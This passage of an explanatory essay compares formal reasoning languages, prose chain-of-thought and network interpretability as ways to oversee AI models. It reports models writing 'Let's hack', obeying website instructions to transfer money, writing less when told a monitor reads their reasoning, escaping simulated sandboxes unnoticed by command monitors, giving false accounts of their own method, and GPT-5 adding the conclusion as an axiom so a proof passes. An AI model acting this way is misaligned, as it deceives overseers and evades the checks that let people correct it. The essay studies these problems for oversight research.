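
reply = ask("Answer from these policies only.", question, useful)
```

Each `ask` is a separate call to the model, which sees only the text in the brackets. The software might record the following log:

| Step | The model sees | The model returns |
|---|---|---|
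| 1 | Email | "Can I return a lamp I bought six weeks ago?" |
| 2 | Question, returns policy | yes |
| 2 | Question, damage policy | no |
| 2 | Question, delivery policy | no |
| 3 | Question, returns policy | "Sorry, you had 30 days to return it." |

The reply is wrong, and the log shows that the mistake began when the first call left out the crack. The output of every later call was reasonable given its input. Someone can put the crack back into the question and rerun the program from step 2.

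The log also shows that the model did not see the damage policy when it wrote the reply, because the software never passed it on. If the model instead wrote a named-step trace in one go, it would see the whole email and all three policies throughout, and a reader couldn't be sure what had influenced the last step.

The log doesn't record why the first call left out the crack. The shop could ask the model for a reason, but the answer would be more prose, which might not describe the actual cause. Restricting answers to "yes" and "no" also discards information, since a model that was almost undecided about the damage policy would give the same "no" as one that was certain. Recording the model's probability for each answer would help, provided those probabilities are a good guide to how often it is right.

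The log also doesn't show whether the model got the 30 days from the policy or from its training, since many shops allow 30 days. To find out, the shop can change the policy to 60 days and repeat step 3. If the model still refuses the return, it is probably not relying on the document.

Even a call that returns a single word could involve a lot of hidden reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra can solve hard mathematics problems without writing out intermediate steps. Dividing a task into small calls therefore limits what each call receives and returns, but not how much reasoning the model does in between. This is a problem for the 2023 proposal, which depended on keeping the part that nobody understands small.

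### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Many tasks are hard to break down before someone has done them. Joshi says this is true of software, where a specification is a first guess and engineers discover the difficulties as they build. He therefore suggests using the model to brainstorm while designing the language in rounds, then using the language for routine work once its design is stable.

That makes sense for a shop that answers thousands of similar emails, but a research problem may need solving only once. Nobody could have written a workflow in advance for proving the Unique Games Conjecture, because the proof depended on a new idea. Leahy and Alfour hoped to turn the techniques that mathematicians pass on by word of mouth into reusable programs. Those programs would help only when a known technique was enough.

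They accepted that some abilities, such as a feel for style, don't belong in a program. For these, they proposed training a model on one piece of knowledge at a time, checking what it had learned from each, and undoing any lesson with unwanted effects. Ideally, they would start with a model that had learned patterns but no facts, which they couldn't afford to build. If the method worked, people would know more about what a network had learned, but they still couldn't read its reasoning as they can read a program.

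### Steps that people review only one at a time

Simple parts can combine into a system that nobody understands, and Leahy and Alfour say they almost always do. Their example is Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 acted only through short programs called skills, which it wrote itself and could reuse in later skills. Some were sensible, such as one for crafting a chest, but others were oddly narrow, such as one for catching five fish safely and the second version of a skill for mining five pieces of coal. A person could read any of these programs without learning how the whole collection would behave.

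Workflows written by people have the same problem. A workflow with 20 yes/no decisions in a row has about a million (2^20) possible routes, so a reviewer can approve each decision without having reviewed the routes.

Software can check some properties of all the routes through a program at once. Scotti and colleagues would use formal tools to prove that a script always finishes and has no unreachable steps. Similar tools could prove that a refund program never pays out without a manager's approval. This is a considerable advantage over free-form reasoning, because the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong or deceptive, as long as the model has no other way to make a payment. These checks don't cover the meaning of the text that passes between steps, so they wouldn't have caught the missing crack.

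### Competition from general agents

A company that builds each workflow by hand may lose to one that gives the whole job to a general agent. Conjecture conceded in 2023 that its path was slower and made a comparison with chess programs. Deep Blue required a lot of specialized human work, while AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was far stronger and in some ways simpler. The mathematical results of late 2026 fit that pattern, since they came from general models.

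Leahy replied that businesses care more about reliability than brilliance, and would accept a model that wrote worse poetry than GPT-4 if it did exactly what they asked. This is plausible for refunds, where mistakes cost money and the task rarely changes. But the advantage of a fixed workflow shrinks as general agents become more reliable, and neither Leahy nor Joshi compared the two on the same job.

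For the most powerful systems, the roadmap assumes that society will make a political choice not to go straight for superintelligence, just as it avoids building other catastrophic technologies. Without that choice, developers who take the slower path have no protection from those who don't.

A compromise would be to let a general agent write the workflow and have people approve it before it runs. This would save much of the work, but the reviewers might understand the program less well than if they had written it. In Joshi's experience, writing code forces people to think through each design decision in a way that reviewing it rarely does.

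## The view that prose or the network itself is the better place to look

Some researchers would not ask models to reason in a formal notation. Many of them want overseers to keep reading the model's prose, which often shows what the model intends. Others distrust anything a model writes, in prose or in code, and want to work out what it is doing by examining the network itself.

### What prose can show

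AI companies already use monitors, usually other language models, to read an agent's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. The agent's reasoning often reveals misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage", and of one that wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website.

In a small language for payments, that last step might be:

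```
transfer(amount=500, to="account 17")
```

A type checker would accept this line, and a reader can see the amount and the recipient. But it doesn't show that the order came from a website instead of the user, which is what an overseer most needs to know. The designers could add a field for the reason, but they would then have to list every possible reason in advance, including the bad ones, or let the model fill in the field in prose. Doubt is just as hard to express. If a model writes "I'm not sure I'm allowed to delete this file", a monitor gets a useful warning that most small languages lack the means to state.

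The joint paper gives two reasons to expect useful information in the prose. The more important one is that models sometimes have to write their reasoning down. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, passes each word through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can't return to an early one unless the model writes it as a word, which then passes through all the layers as input. So when a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down some intermediate results. People can usually understand what it writes, because it learned to write from human text and mostly uses words in their ordinary senses.

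The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they could do the task without it. This is weaker grounds for trust, since training could remove this tendency or a model could suppress it when it detects a monitor.

The researchers also worry about how developers train the chain of thought. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for how its reasoning looks, so the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the text. If developers started rewarding reasoning that is short, looks valid or follows a certain style, the text might become a worse guide to how the model decides. This is a serious objection to formal traces, because rewarding a model for following a format is a way of rewarding style. It applies less to Leng and colleagues, who taught their model the format by imitation and then rewarded correct answers,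 than to anyone who rewards traces for passing an audit. The joint paper also concedes that supervising the reasoning could make models safer, and that the tradeoff needs more research.

Measurements from 2025 favoured prose. Emmons and colleagues graded traces from five models, and all five scored at least 95% on both legibility and completeness. The researchers checked the grader by damaging good traces. Deleting an important step lowered the completeness score, and putting the text into code lowered the legibility score. The test used only hard questions that the models answered correctly, and it gave them no incentive to hide anything. The grading rules also penalise traces that aren't in the user's language, so a Datalog answer to an English question would probably score badly.

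### How the case for prose stands in December 2026

The argument that models have to write their reasoning down has weakened most. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed the design of its models so that they can compute for longer before writing each word of the chain of thought. Models that can do this have to write down less of their reasoning.

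*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that without writing any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can do about half of the tasks that take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. But even the low end of the range is well ahead of the same researchers' earlier forecast, which was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

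Models' ability to reason without writing seems to come from general progress rather than one unusual design, which makes it more worrying. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text, the basic skill that developers train into every language model. Some design changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a different ability, control over what the chain of thought contains. The researchers expect both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

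Models' control over their chain of thought has grown quickly. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to change their reasoning when asked. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports more recent results for traces of about 1,000 tokens, in which GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to change its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only commands and no written reasoning.

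These abilities don't prove that models are hiding anything. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in separate tests. AISI found that models still have trouble keeping a subject out of their reasoning when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records, a case where supporters of prose would want to be able to read the reasoning, it still showed what the agents were doing.

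AISI also tested monitors that couldn't read a model's reasoning. It told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their commands. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version of Mythos with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in their technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

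### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that a model's prose reasoning can be unreliable even when the model needs it to reach its answer. They had open models diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. For their main test, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so it could not have settled on the diagnosis first and made up the reasoning afterwards.

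The researchers then deleted one entry from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled many new answers. If a model is right 50% of the time with the entry and 40% without it, they reason that the entry must have influenced at least (50 − 40) / 50, or a fifth, of the correct answers. A trustworthy chain of thought should mention it as a factor at least that often.

For Qwen3-8B, the minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a note about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Its reasoning almost never listed either as a factor, although it sometimes repeated them when summarizing the record.

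Entries such as the patient's sex seem to influence the diagnosis mostly through small changes to the reasoning along the way, none of which mention the entry. If an entry changed the diagnosis only at the last moment, the chain of thought would have little to show. To test for such a late effect, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the entry and revealed the entry only once the model had settled on an answer. The patient's sex then had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine note about 14%.

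Bürger and colleagues suspect that a monitor would do better with behaviour that requires a long stretch of dedicated reasoning, as planning to sabotage a project might. They haven't tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how often a leading model could hide a dangerous plan. It does show that a model's chain of thought can be incomplete even when the model needs it.

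### What could be done for prose

Developers could spend somewhat more on computing to get more readable reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, and that a smaller model with a long chain can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model then uses more computing power for each answer, which is expensive for a company with millions of users.

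Extra training might also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) restored much of the monitorability of models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it made ordinary models easier to monitor too. The training doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are doing any of this. The joint paper recommended that developers publish their measurements, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published all four of the indicators it calls for. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the joint paper, has warned against a race into unmonitorability.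 Tomek Korbak, who led the joint paper and later worked at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reported.

### Would a formal language escape these problems?

A domain-specific language does little to make a model's reasoning more transparent or measurable if the model writes the whole trace. A model that can work out an answer without writing down its reasoning can also write a plausible program that leads to that answer, and an overseer could learn no more about why the model chose that program than they could from prose.

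To write its reasoning in a fixed set of named steps, a model also has to control its chain of thought, which is the ability that worries OpenAI. A model that can do this reliably can probably also leave out a subject when it has reason to. Developers could let the model reason in prose first and write the formal version afterwards, which keeps the prose available to a monitor, but the formal version may not match the prose.

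An agent's commands to a computer are formal text, so they provide some evidence of how much an overseer can learn from formal text alone. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better in practical settings when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only the agent's actions. A language designed for reasoning might reveal more than a list of commands, which isn't designed to explain anything. Still, the result suggests that replacing prose with code would lose useful information that could be kept by adding code to the prose instead.

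Unmentioned influences are the one problem that a formal system can partly solve, if ordinary software controls what the model sees. In a workflow made of separate calls, the software could remove the patient's sex from the call that chooses a diagnosis. The patient's sex could then influence that step only if something else in the record, such as a pregnancy, revealed it. Nobody would have to rely on the model to mention its influence. But someone has to decide in advance what the model shouldn't see. In Bürger and colleagues' tests, the patient's sex made correct diagnoses more likely, so removing it would have made the model less accurate.

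### A language for what the network computes

The more radical sceptics think choosing between prose and code doesn't solve the problem, since the model writes both. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 when its internal activity showed a different method, and it could have written the same false account in Python. A program would be much better evidence of the model's reasoning if researchers derived it from the network instead of asking the model for it.

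That requires a language whose operations match what a network can do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed one for transformers, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). The two main parts of a transformer layer are attention, in which each position in the text collects information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. For attention, RASP has `select`, which chooses the positions to collect from, and `aggregate`, which averages the values found there. Its counterparts to the feed-forward part are ordinary operations, such as comparing or adding, that apply to one position at a time.

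Suppose an inspector checks four pens and writes G for each good one and B for each broken one, giving G B G B. This program finds what share of the pens so far were broken:

```
is_broken = (tokens == "B")
so_far    = select(indices, indices, <=)
share     = aggregate(so_far, is_broken)
```

In the first line, `tokens` is the text, and the program writes 1 for each B and 0 for everything else. In the second, `indices` are the position numbers, and each position selects itself and every position before it. In the third, each position averages the 1s and 0s at the positions it selected.

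| Pen | `is_broken` | Positions in `so_far` | `share` |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | First | 0 |
| B | 1 | First two | 1/2 |
| G | 0 | First three | 1/3 |
| B | 1 | All four | 1/2 |

A transformer can do the first line in a feed-forward part and the other two with a single attention head, which makes one such selection and average. RASP has no loops that run until a condition is met, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues could therefore use a program's length to estimate how many layers a network needs for a task such as sorting.

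RASP by itself doesn't reveal what an existing network does, and neither does Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2023. Tracr works in the opposite direction, turning a RASP program into a transformer that carries it out. It calculates the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) instead of training them. Researchers mainly use it to test methods for studying networks. If someone claims that a method can find the algorithm inside a transformer, others can try it on the pen counter, whose algorithm they already know. A method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence, because a compiled network keeps its variables separate, whereas a trained one usually mixes them together.

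### Training networks that convert into programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen tried to train a transformer that people could read as a program. They restricted it so that each attention head reads particular named variables, looks at one position at a time and stores its result in a new variable. After training, software converts the network into an equivalent Python program, which is faithful to the network's computation by construction.

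The method worked on small versions of tasks such as sorting a list and matching brackets, and on simple language tasks such as finding names in a sentence. But the restricted networks did worse than ordinary ones as inputs grew longer, and some programs were so long that readers needed a debugger to follow them.

More recent work tries to recover programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) rewrites a trained network as a large RASP program, then reduces it to the parts that the behaviour depends on. This often produced a short, readable program, but the networks were small and performed tasks such as sorting and recognizing simple patterns.

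At OpenAI, Leo Gao and colleagues made more progress with real text in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, which leaves few connections to trace. One task was to close a quoted string with the matching quotation mark, single or double. They found that the network first detects quotation marks and classifies each as single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. Anyone who can read the pen counter could write this in RASP, using one operation on single positions followed by a `select` and an `aggregate`.

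The researchers said it remained difficult to keep a network understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Qwen3-8B, a small model, has 8 billion parameters. Sparse networks also cost far more to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, so a company that built its main product this way would have to spend much more or accept a much less capable model.

Researchers can only partly describe the computation inside large models. Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and said that its method captured only a fraction of the computation and that people needed hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method is useful for investigating one suspicious answer, but much too slow for examining millions of them.

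A probe, a simple classifier like the one Cox and colleagues used to predict answers, is much faster. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared several ways to detect whether a model's answer relied on a hint it had been given. Probing the model's activity at the answer was the most consistent method, and it worked even for models that did their intermediate reasoning internally instead of in words. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is looking into this kind of monitoring for Astra.

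But a probe can detect only what someone trained it to detect. Here the researchers knew they were looking for hints and had examples with and without them. When a model writes "Let's sabotage", a monitor reading the text can detect a plan that nobody had thought to look for.

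## Whether the formal text says what the question says

Solvers and proof checkers work only on the formal text, so they can't catch a mistranslation of the original question. Supporters of formal reasoning accept this but think the method is still worthwhile, since people then have to check a short translation instead of a long argument. Sceptics reply that understanding the question is often the hardest part of answering it, so formal reasoning mostly moves the errors into the translation. Clark and Katz (2026) make the same point in *FOL-Proof*, but they also built a tool to catch these errors.

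The meaning of a name doesn't affect how a solver processes a formula, just as it doesn't affect how Python runs a program. A model might translate "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B" as `Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B)`. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that the formula would be logically identical if its names were P1, P2 and R.

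### Testing whether models exploit the gap

A model that controls both the translation and the proof could make the proof easy by translating badly. Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming, which they define as a translation error that lets a proof succeed that would fail with an accurate translation. The definition includes unintentional errors.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 attempted 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a benchmark called Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to translate them into Lean and determine whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain. If Lean rejected the code, the model saw the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts.

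In one-pass generation, the model wrote the translation and the proof together. In some runs it could choose its answer. In others it had to prove a given answer or report failure, and some of these prompts also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. In the two-stage pipeline, the first call wrote the premises and the conclusion in Lean. The second call received that file and the original question, with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else.

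The researchers looked for three warning signals:

- Lean accepts the proof, but the answer is wrong.
- The model proves a conclusion true in one run and false in another.
- The second stage changes the premises or the conclusion that the first stage wrote.

In one-pass generation, 87% to 99% of the files compiled, and the researchers found no systematic gaming. Models that could choose freely were right in 94% to 98% of the cases where they answered true or false. When told to prove something that didn't follow, they usually reported failure.

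A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 wrong answers from these runs and found an accurate translation in 95 of them. Inaccurate translations accounted for 35% of the errors in runs with the hint and 16% in runs without it, so the hint may have encouraged some bad translations, though the numbers are small.

The figure of 95 is less reassuring than it seems. An accurate translation and a valid proof can lead to a wrong answer only if the benchmark is at fault or the model reports something other than what it proved. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty problems in FOLIO, most with premises that contradict each other, and these could explain some of the 95. But when they checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they also found six errors it had missed. In one problem it misjudged, the translation had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

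The problem was clearer in the two-stage pipeline, where GPT-5 added axioms, meaning statements that Lean accepts without proof, in 107 of 909 runs. The judge classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 of them the added axiom was the conclusion itself. Another 17 added common knowledge that the premises left out, 13 added something with no basis at all, and 12 created a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts at a proof.

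DeepSeek-R1 changed the premises only twice. Its errors came in the first stage, when there was nothing yet to compare the translation with. Kim and colleagues give no total for these errors, so the results don't show which of the two models translated more accurately.

### A valid proof of very little

Case 177 shows both kinds of failure. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic Games. (The problem predates the Paris Games of 2024.) Without Lean's keywords, the two models wrote:

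```
GPT-5
  Premise:      WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
  Conclusion:   WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics
  Added axiom:  WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics

DeepSeek-R1
  Premise:      wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
  Conclusion:   wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
```

GPT-5 accurately translated the premise as a statement about a place, but the conclusion is about an event, and nothing in the file connected the two. The proof needed a rule that whoever wins the most medals in a host city wins the most at the Games held there. GPT-5 instead added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof because any statement follows from itself, and it would have accepted a proof that Iceland won the most medals if that had been the axiom. GPT-5 then gave its answer as uncertain, so Lean's acceptance of the file, taken alone, suggested more confidence in the conclusion than GPT-5's answer did.

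DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. The model wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but it used the reading anyway and correctly answered true. The second stage changed nothing, so no warning signal appeared, and the judge also missed the problem.

DeepSeek-R1's reading is defensible, since most people would take "in Tokyo" to mean at the Tokyo Games. But the one step the problem was meant to test took place during the translation, where Lean couldn't check it. The missing rule would also be false if it covered every Games held in a city, because Tokyo hosted the Games in 1964 as well, when the Soviet Union won the most medals.

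### Types of error

Kim and colleagues list 13 types of error. Eight come from earlier studies of how students and language models translate single sentences. The other five concern the premises as a set, or conditions that the translation leaves out. Here is each type with a simple illustration:

| Category | Type of error | Original | Formal version, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Wrong connective | If it rains, the match is off | It is raining and the match is off |
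| | Wrong negation | The shop is not open | The shop is open |
| | Wrong quantifier | Every guest sang | At least one guest sang |
| | Wrong direction | If it is a dog, it is an animal | If it is an animal, it is a dog |
| | Wrong scope | If any guest leaves, the alarm sounds | If all the guests leave, the alarm sounds |
| | Wrong predicate | Ann likes Bob | Ann loves Bob |
| | Wrong entity | The cat is asleep | The dog is asleep |
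| | Wrong argument order | Ann taught Bob | Bob taught Ann |
| Fabrication | Fabricated axiom | (Nothing about Ann's age) | Ann is an adult |
| | Conclusion as axiom | Did Ann pass? | Ann passed |
| Omission | Missing axiom | Cats are animals | (Nothing) |
| | Dropped antecedent | Everyone who has paid may enter | Everyone may enter |
| Contradiction | Induced contradiction | The door is open | The door is open, and the door is not open |

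Lean would accept any of these as a premise. Some would make a proof fail, which at least alerts the user. The dangerous ones make a proof easier, as dropping a condition from a premise usually does.

### Several translations and a vote

One remedy is to have a model translate the question several times and keep the most common version. This helps with random errors. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. If each translation has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't help when all three translations share the same misreading.

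Counting the votes can also be difficult. Brunello and colleagues give three acceptable translations of "Every student passed some exam". One treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another treats "passed some exam" as a single property, and the third brings in grades. A solver would not show them to be equivalent, so a simple vote would end in a three-way tie.

Law is a harder test. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, matched up the conditions across versions, and a solver searched for cases where two versions led to different verdicts. Roughly half of the pairs with enough in common to compare differed on at least one case.

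One such case concerned a system that infers people's race from their faces and is sold to the police. Four models wrote versions of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act that prohibited the system, and four others wrote versions that allowed it. The versions differed over whether an exception for law enforcement stands alone or applies only to lawfully acquired data, and legal commentators disagree about the same clause. A vote can't settle that dispute, and if the split had been five to three, adopting the majority's reading would have hidden it.

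Comparing translations by different models also misses errors that the models share. In translating a provision on unfair contracts, two models treated one example of a non-negotiated term as the full definition. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic problems, combined translations by two models with expert review but still warns that shared misreadings may remain. Agreement can work better as a test of a finished translation. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) reports that two models were better at noticing subtle differences when both had to approve a formal statement.

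Clark and Katz avoid some shared errors by getting the second translation from an English grammar that linguists wrote by hand. Software uses the grammar to work out the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver checks whether the model's formula matches any of them. "Every student read a book" has two readings, because the students may or may not have read the same book, and the tool accepts a formula for either. If it can't complete the search, it gives no verdict.

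The tool was almost always right when it gave an answer, though three of the four benchmarks were existing sets of reasoning problems with fairly regular sentences. It can't determine which reading of an ambiguous sentence the writer meant, so a formula that allows different books passes even if an earlier sentence makes clear that the class had one set book.

### Translating back into prose

Another remedy is to translate the formula back into English and check whether the meaning has changed. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) add a third step, in which the model translates the new English text into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model looks for the first faulty step and repairs it.

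They tried this on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. After repair, the share of traffic rules with matching formulas rose from 44.7% to 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 61.3% to 82.7% for GPT-5.2.

These gains overstate the improvement in the translations. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, and the first formula leaves out the lights. An accurate translation back into English also leaves them out, and so does the next formula, so the two formulas match. The comparison mainly tests the second and third steps, while a user needs to know whether the first is accurate. About three quarters of Claude's repairs for the traffic rules changed the later steps rather than the original formula.

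A match is still some evidence that a translation is accurate, perhaps because rules that are hard to translate cause errors at every step. A separate model compared the original rules with the English versions and found a serious difference in about 16% of the rules with matching formulas and 29% of the others. One of the researchers checked 25 translations without knowing the results. Of the 14 with matching formulas, 13 were accurate and one had a minor error. Of the 11 without, eight were accurate and three had minor errors, so most of the mismatches in this small sample were false alarms. None of the 25 had a major error, so the sample can't show whether the method catches major errors.

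*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports similarly modest results. Its best back-translation method scored 0.66 at separating correct from incorrect formalizations, where guessing scores 0.5. A simpler version scored 0.61, slightly below the 0.62 for a check without back-translation.

### Locking the formalization

The two-stage pipeline was meant to stop a model from changing the premises to suit its proof by fixing them before the proof begins. But in the tests by Kim and colleagues, the model was only instructed to leave the premises unchanged. Because the second call rewrote the whole file, GPT-5 could add axioms. Software could keep the premises fixed by inserting the new proof into the saved file and rejecting any other change.

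That would deal with GPT-5's additions but not with DeepSeek-R1's reading of the medals premise, which was already in the file when it was locked. It would also make some correct conclusions impossible to prove, because the second stage couldn't add common knowledge that the argument needs but the first stage left out.

### Constraints that can give way

A solver normally treats every formula as certain, so one bad translation can make a whole problem impossible. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, let it drop some formulas. Each formula φ gets a weight:

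```
w(φ) = exp(−H(φ))
```

H(φ) measures how uncertain the model was, on average, about each fragment of text as it wrote the formula. If the formulas contradict each other, the solver looks for the consistent subset with the greatest total weight.

Suppose a model translates three clues as "Ann is left of Bob", "Bob is left of Cal" and "Cal is left of Ann", reversing the last one by mistake. No arrangement satisfies all three. If the last clue has a confidence weight of 0.6 and the others 0.9, the solver drops it and finds the right order. But if the model is most confident about the reversed clue, the solver drops a correct one. If the puzzle had only the first two clues and the model reversed one of them, they would not contradict each other, so nothing would prompt a correction.

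The weights made little difference. On a small model, giving every formula the same weight changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Another feature of the system may be more useful. When several answers remain possible, the solver searches for a missing fact that would decide between them, and the model judges whether the text or common knowledge supports that fact. This could supply the missing rule in the medals problem. It again relies on the model's judgment, but about a specific claim that a person could also check.

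With GPT-5.4, the method scored somewhat higher than Logic-LM on three of four benchmarks and equalled it on the other:

| Benchmark | Type of text | Prose, % correct | Logic-LM, % correct | Soft constraints, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Rules about invented creatures | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter | Short, explicit rules | 87.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| LogicalDeduction | Clues about the order of objects | 76.6 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
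| FOLIO | Longer sentences and unstated assumptions | 74.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |

These figures count right answers, however the system reached them. The researchers also counted how often the system produced a reasoning chain with every step justified. With GPT-5.4, it did so on 95% of the PrOntoQA problems but only 42% of the FOLIO problems. The researchers say their method doesn't eliminate translation errors.

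### Human review

People ultimately have to decide what a question means, but they make mistakes too. *ReForm* (2025) found a high error rate in experts' formal versions of mathematical statements. In law, trained readers may disagree about what counts as correct. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues had two annotators judge whether statements followed from passages in confidentiality agreements. The annotators agreed 81% of the time and mostly disagreed about whether a passage contained enough information to support the statement.

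Reviewers can do more if software gives them narrower questions. Vernie and Grabmair turn disagreements between translations into short stories that a lawyer can judge without reading any logic, such as the one about the police system. These verdicts are useful but limited, because a faulty translation can still give the right result in a particular case. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues propose having a solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer, so a lawyer only has to accept or reject those. They haven't tested this with lawyers.

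*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead links each phrase in the original to the part of the formal statement that expresses it. Missing links would show where the formal statement leaves out part of the original or adds something that isn't in it.

### Where the translation is easy and where it is most of the work

Translation is easiest to check when each sentence has an obvious formal counterpart and a reader can test the answer against the original question. Suppose David is three years older than Peter, and ten years ago he was twice as old. Wang, Wei and colleagues give the equations for such a problem:

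```
Age(David) = Age(Peter) + 3
Age(David) − 10 = 2 · (Age(Peter) − 10)
```

In the solution, David is 16 and Peter is 13. Ten years ago they were 6 and 3, so the answer fits both sentences, and a reader can confirm this without looking at the equations. Arithmetic questions can still be ambiguous, like the one about the 5 broken pens, but the ambiguity is usually easy to describe.

Explicit rules are also fairly easy to formalize. In PrOntoQA, sentences such as "Every jompus is a zumpus" use invented words, so the model has no common knowledge to add or leave unsaid. Real rules are harder even when they seem explicit. For 26 of the Texas rules, Amrollahi and colleagues found at least one model whose translation none of their repair methods could fix. Typical causes were exceptions, nested conditions, limits that depended on another quantity, and concepts missing from the formal vocabulary.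 *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that models could turn parts of the US tax code into usable logic programs, but people had to correct many errors.

A contract can rely on assumptions it doesn't state. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues relabelled 400 examples from an existing benchmark according to strict logic. In 71 of them, a statement that had counted as following from the contract no longer did. One contract lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. It follows that the recipient may not use it for any purpose not stated in the agreement, but only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

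A model that formalizes such a contract has to add enough assumptions for the solver to reach conclusions that any lawyer would accept, but adding too many may create obligations that aren't in the contract. One model translated a clause about returning materials and added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract, though the clause mentioned neither.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 74.5% of the time when the Z3 solver computed the result from the model's formulas, and 83.0% when the model judged the same formulas itself. The researchers attribute such gains partly to assumptions the models made but did not write down. All five models they tested sometimes presented a definite verdict as the result of the formal logic when the solver had found that the formulas did not determine an answer.

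Models are also poor at recognizing when a text lacks the information they need to judge it. Feng, Mao and colleagues removed the context and assumptions from 146 mathematical items and asked models to judge whether the formal statements matched the originals. Astra identified only 28.2% of the items that nobody could decide without the missing information.

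## Whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer

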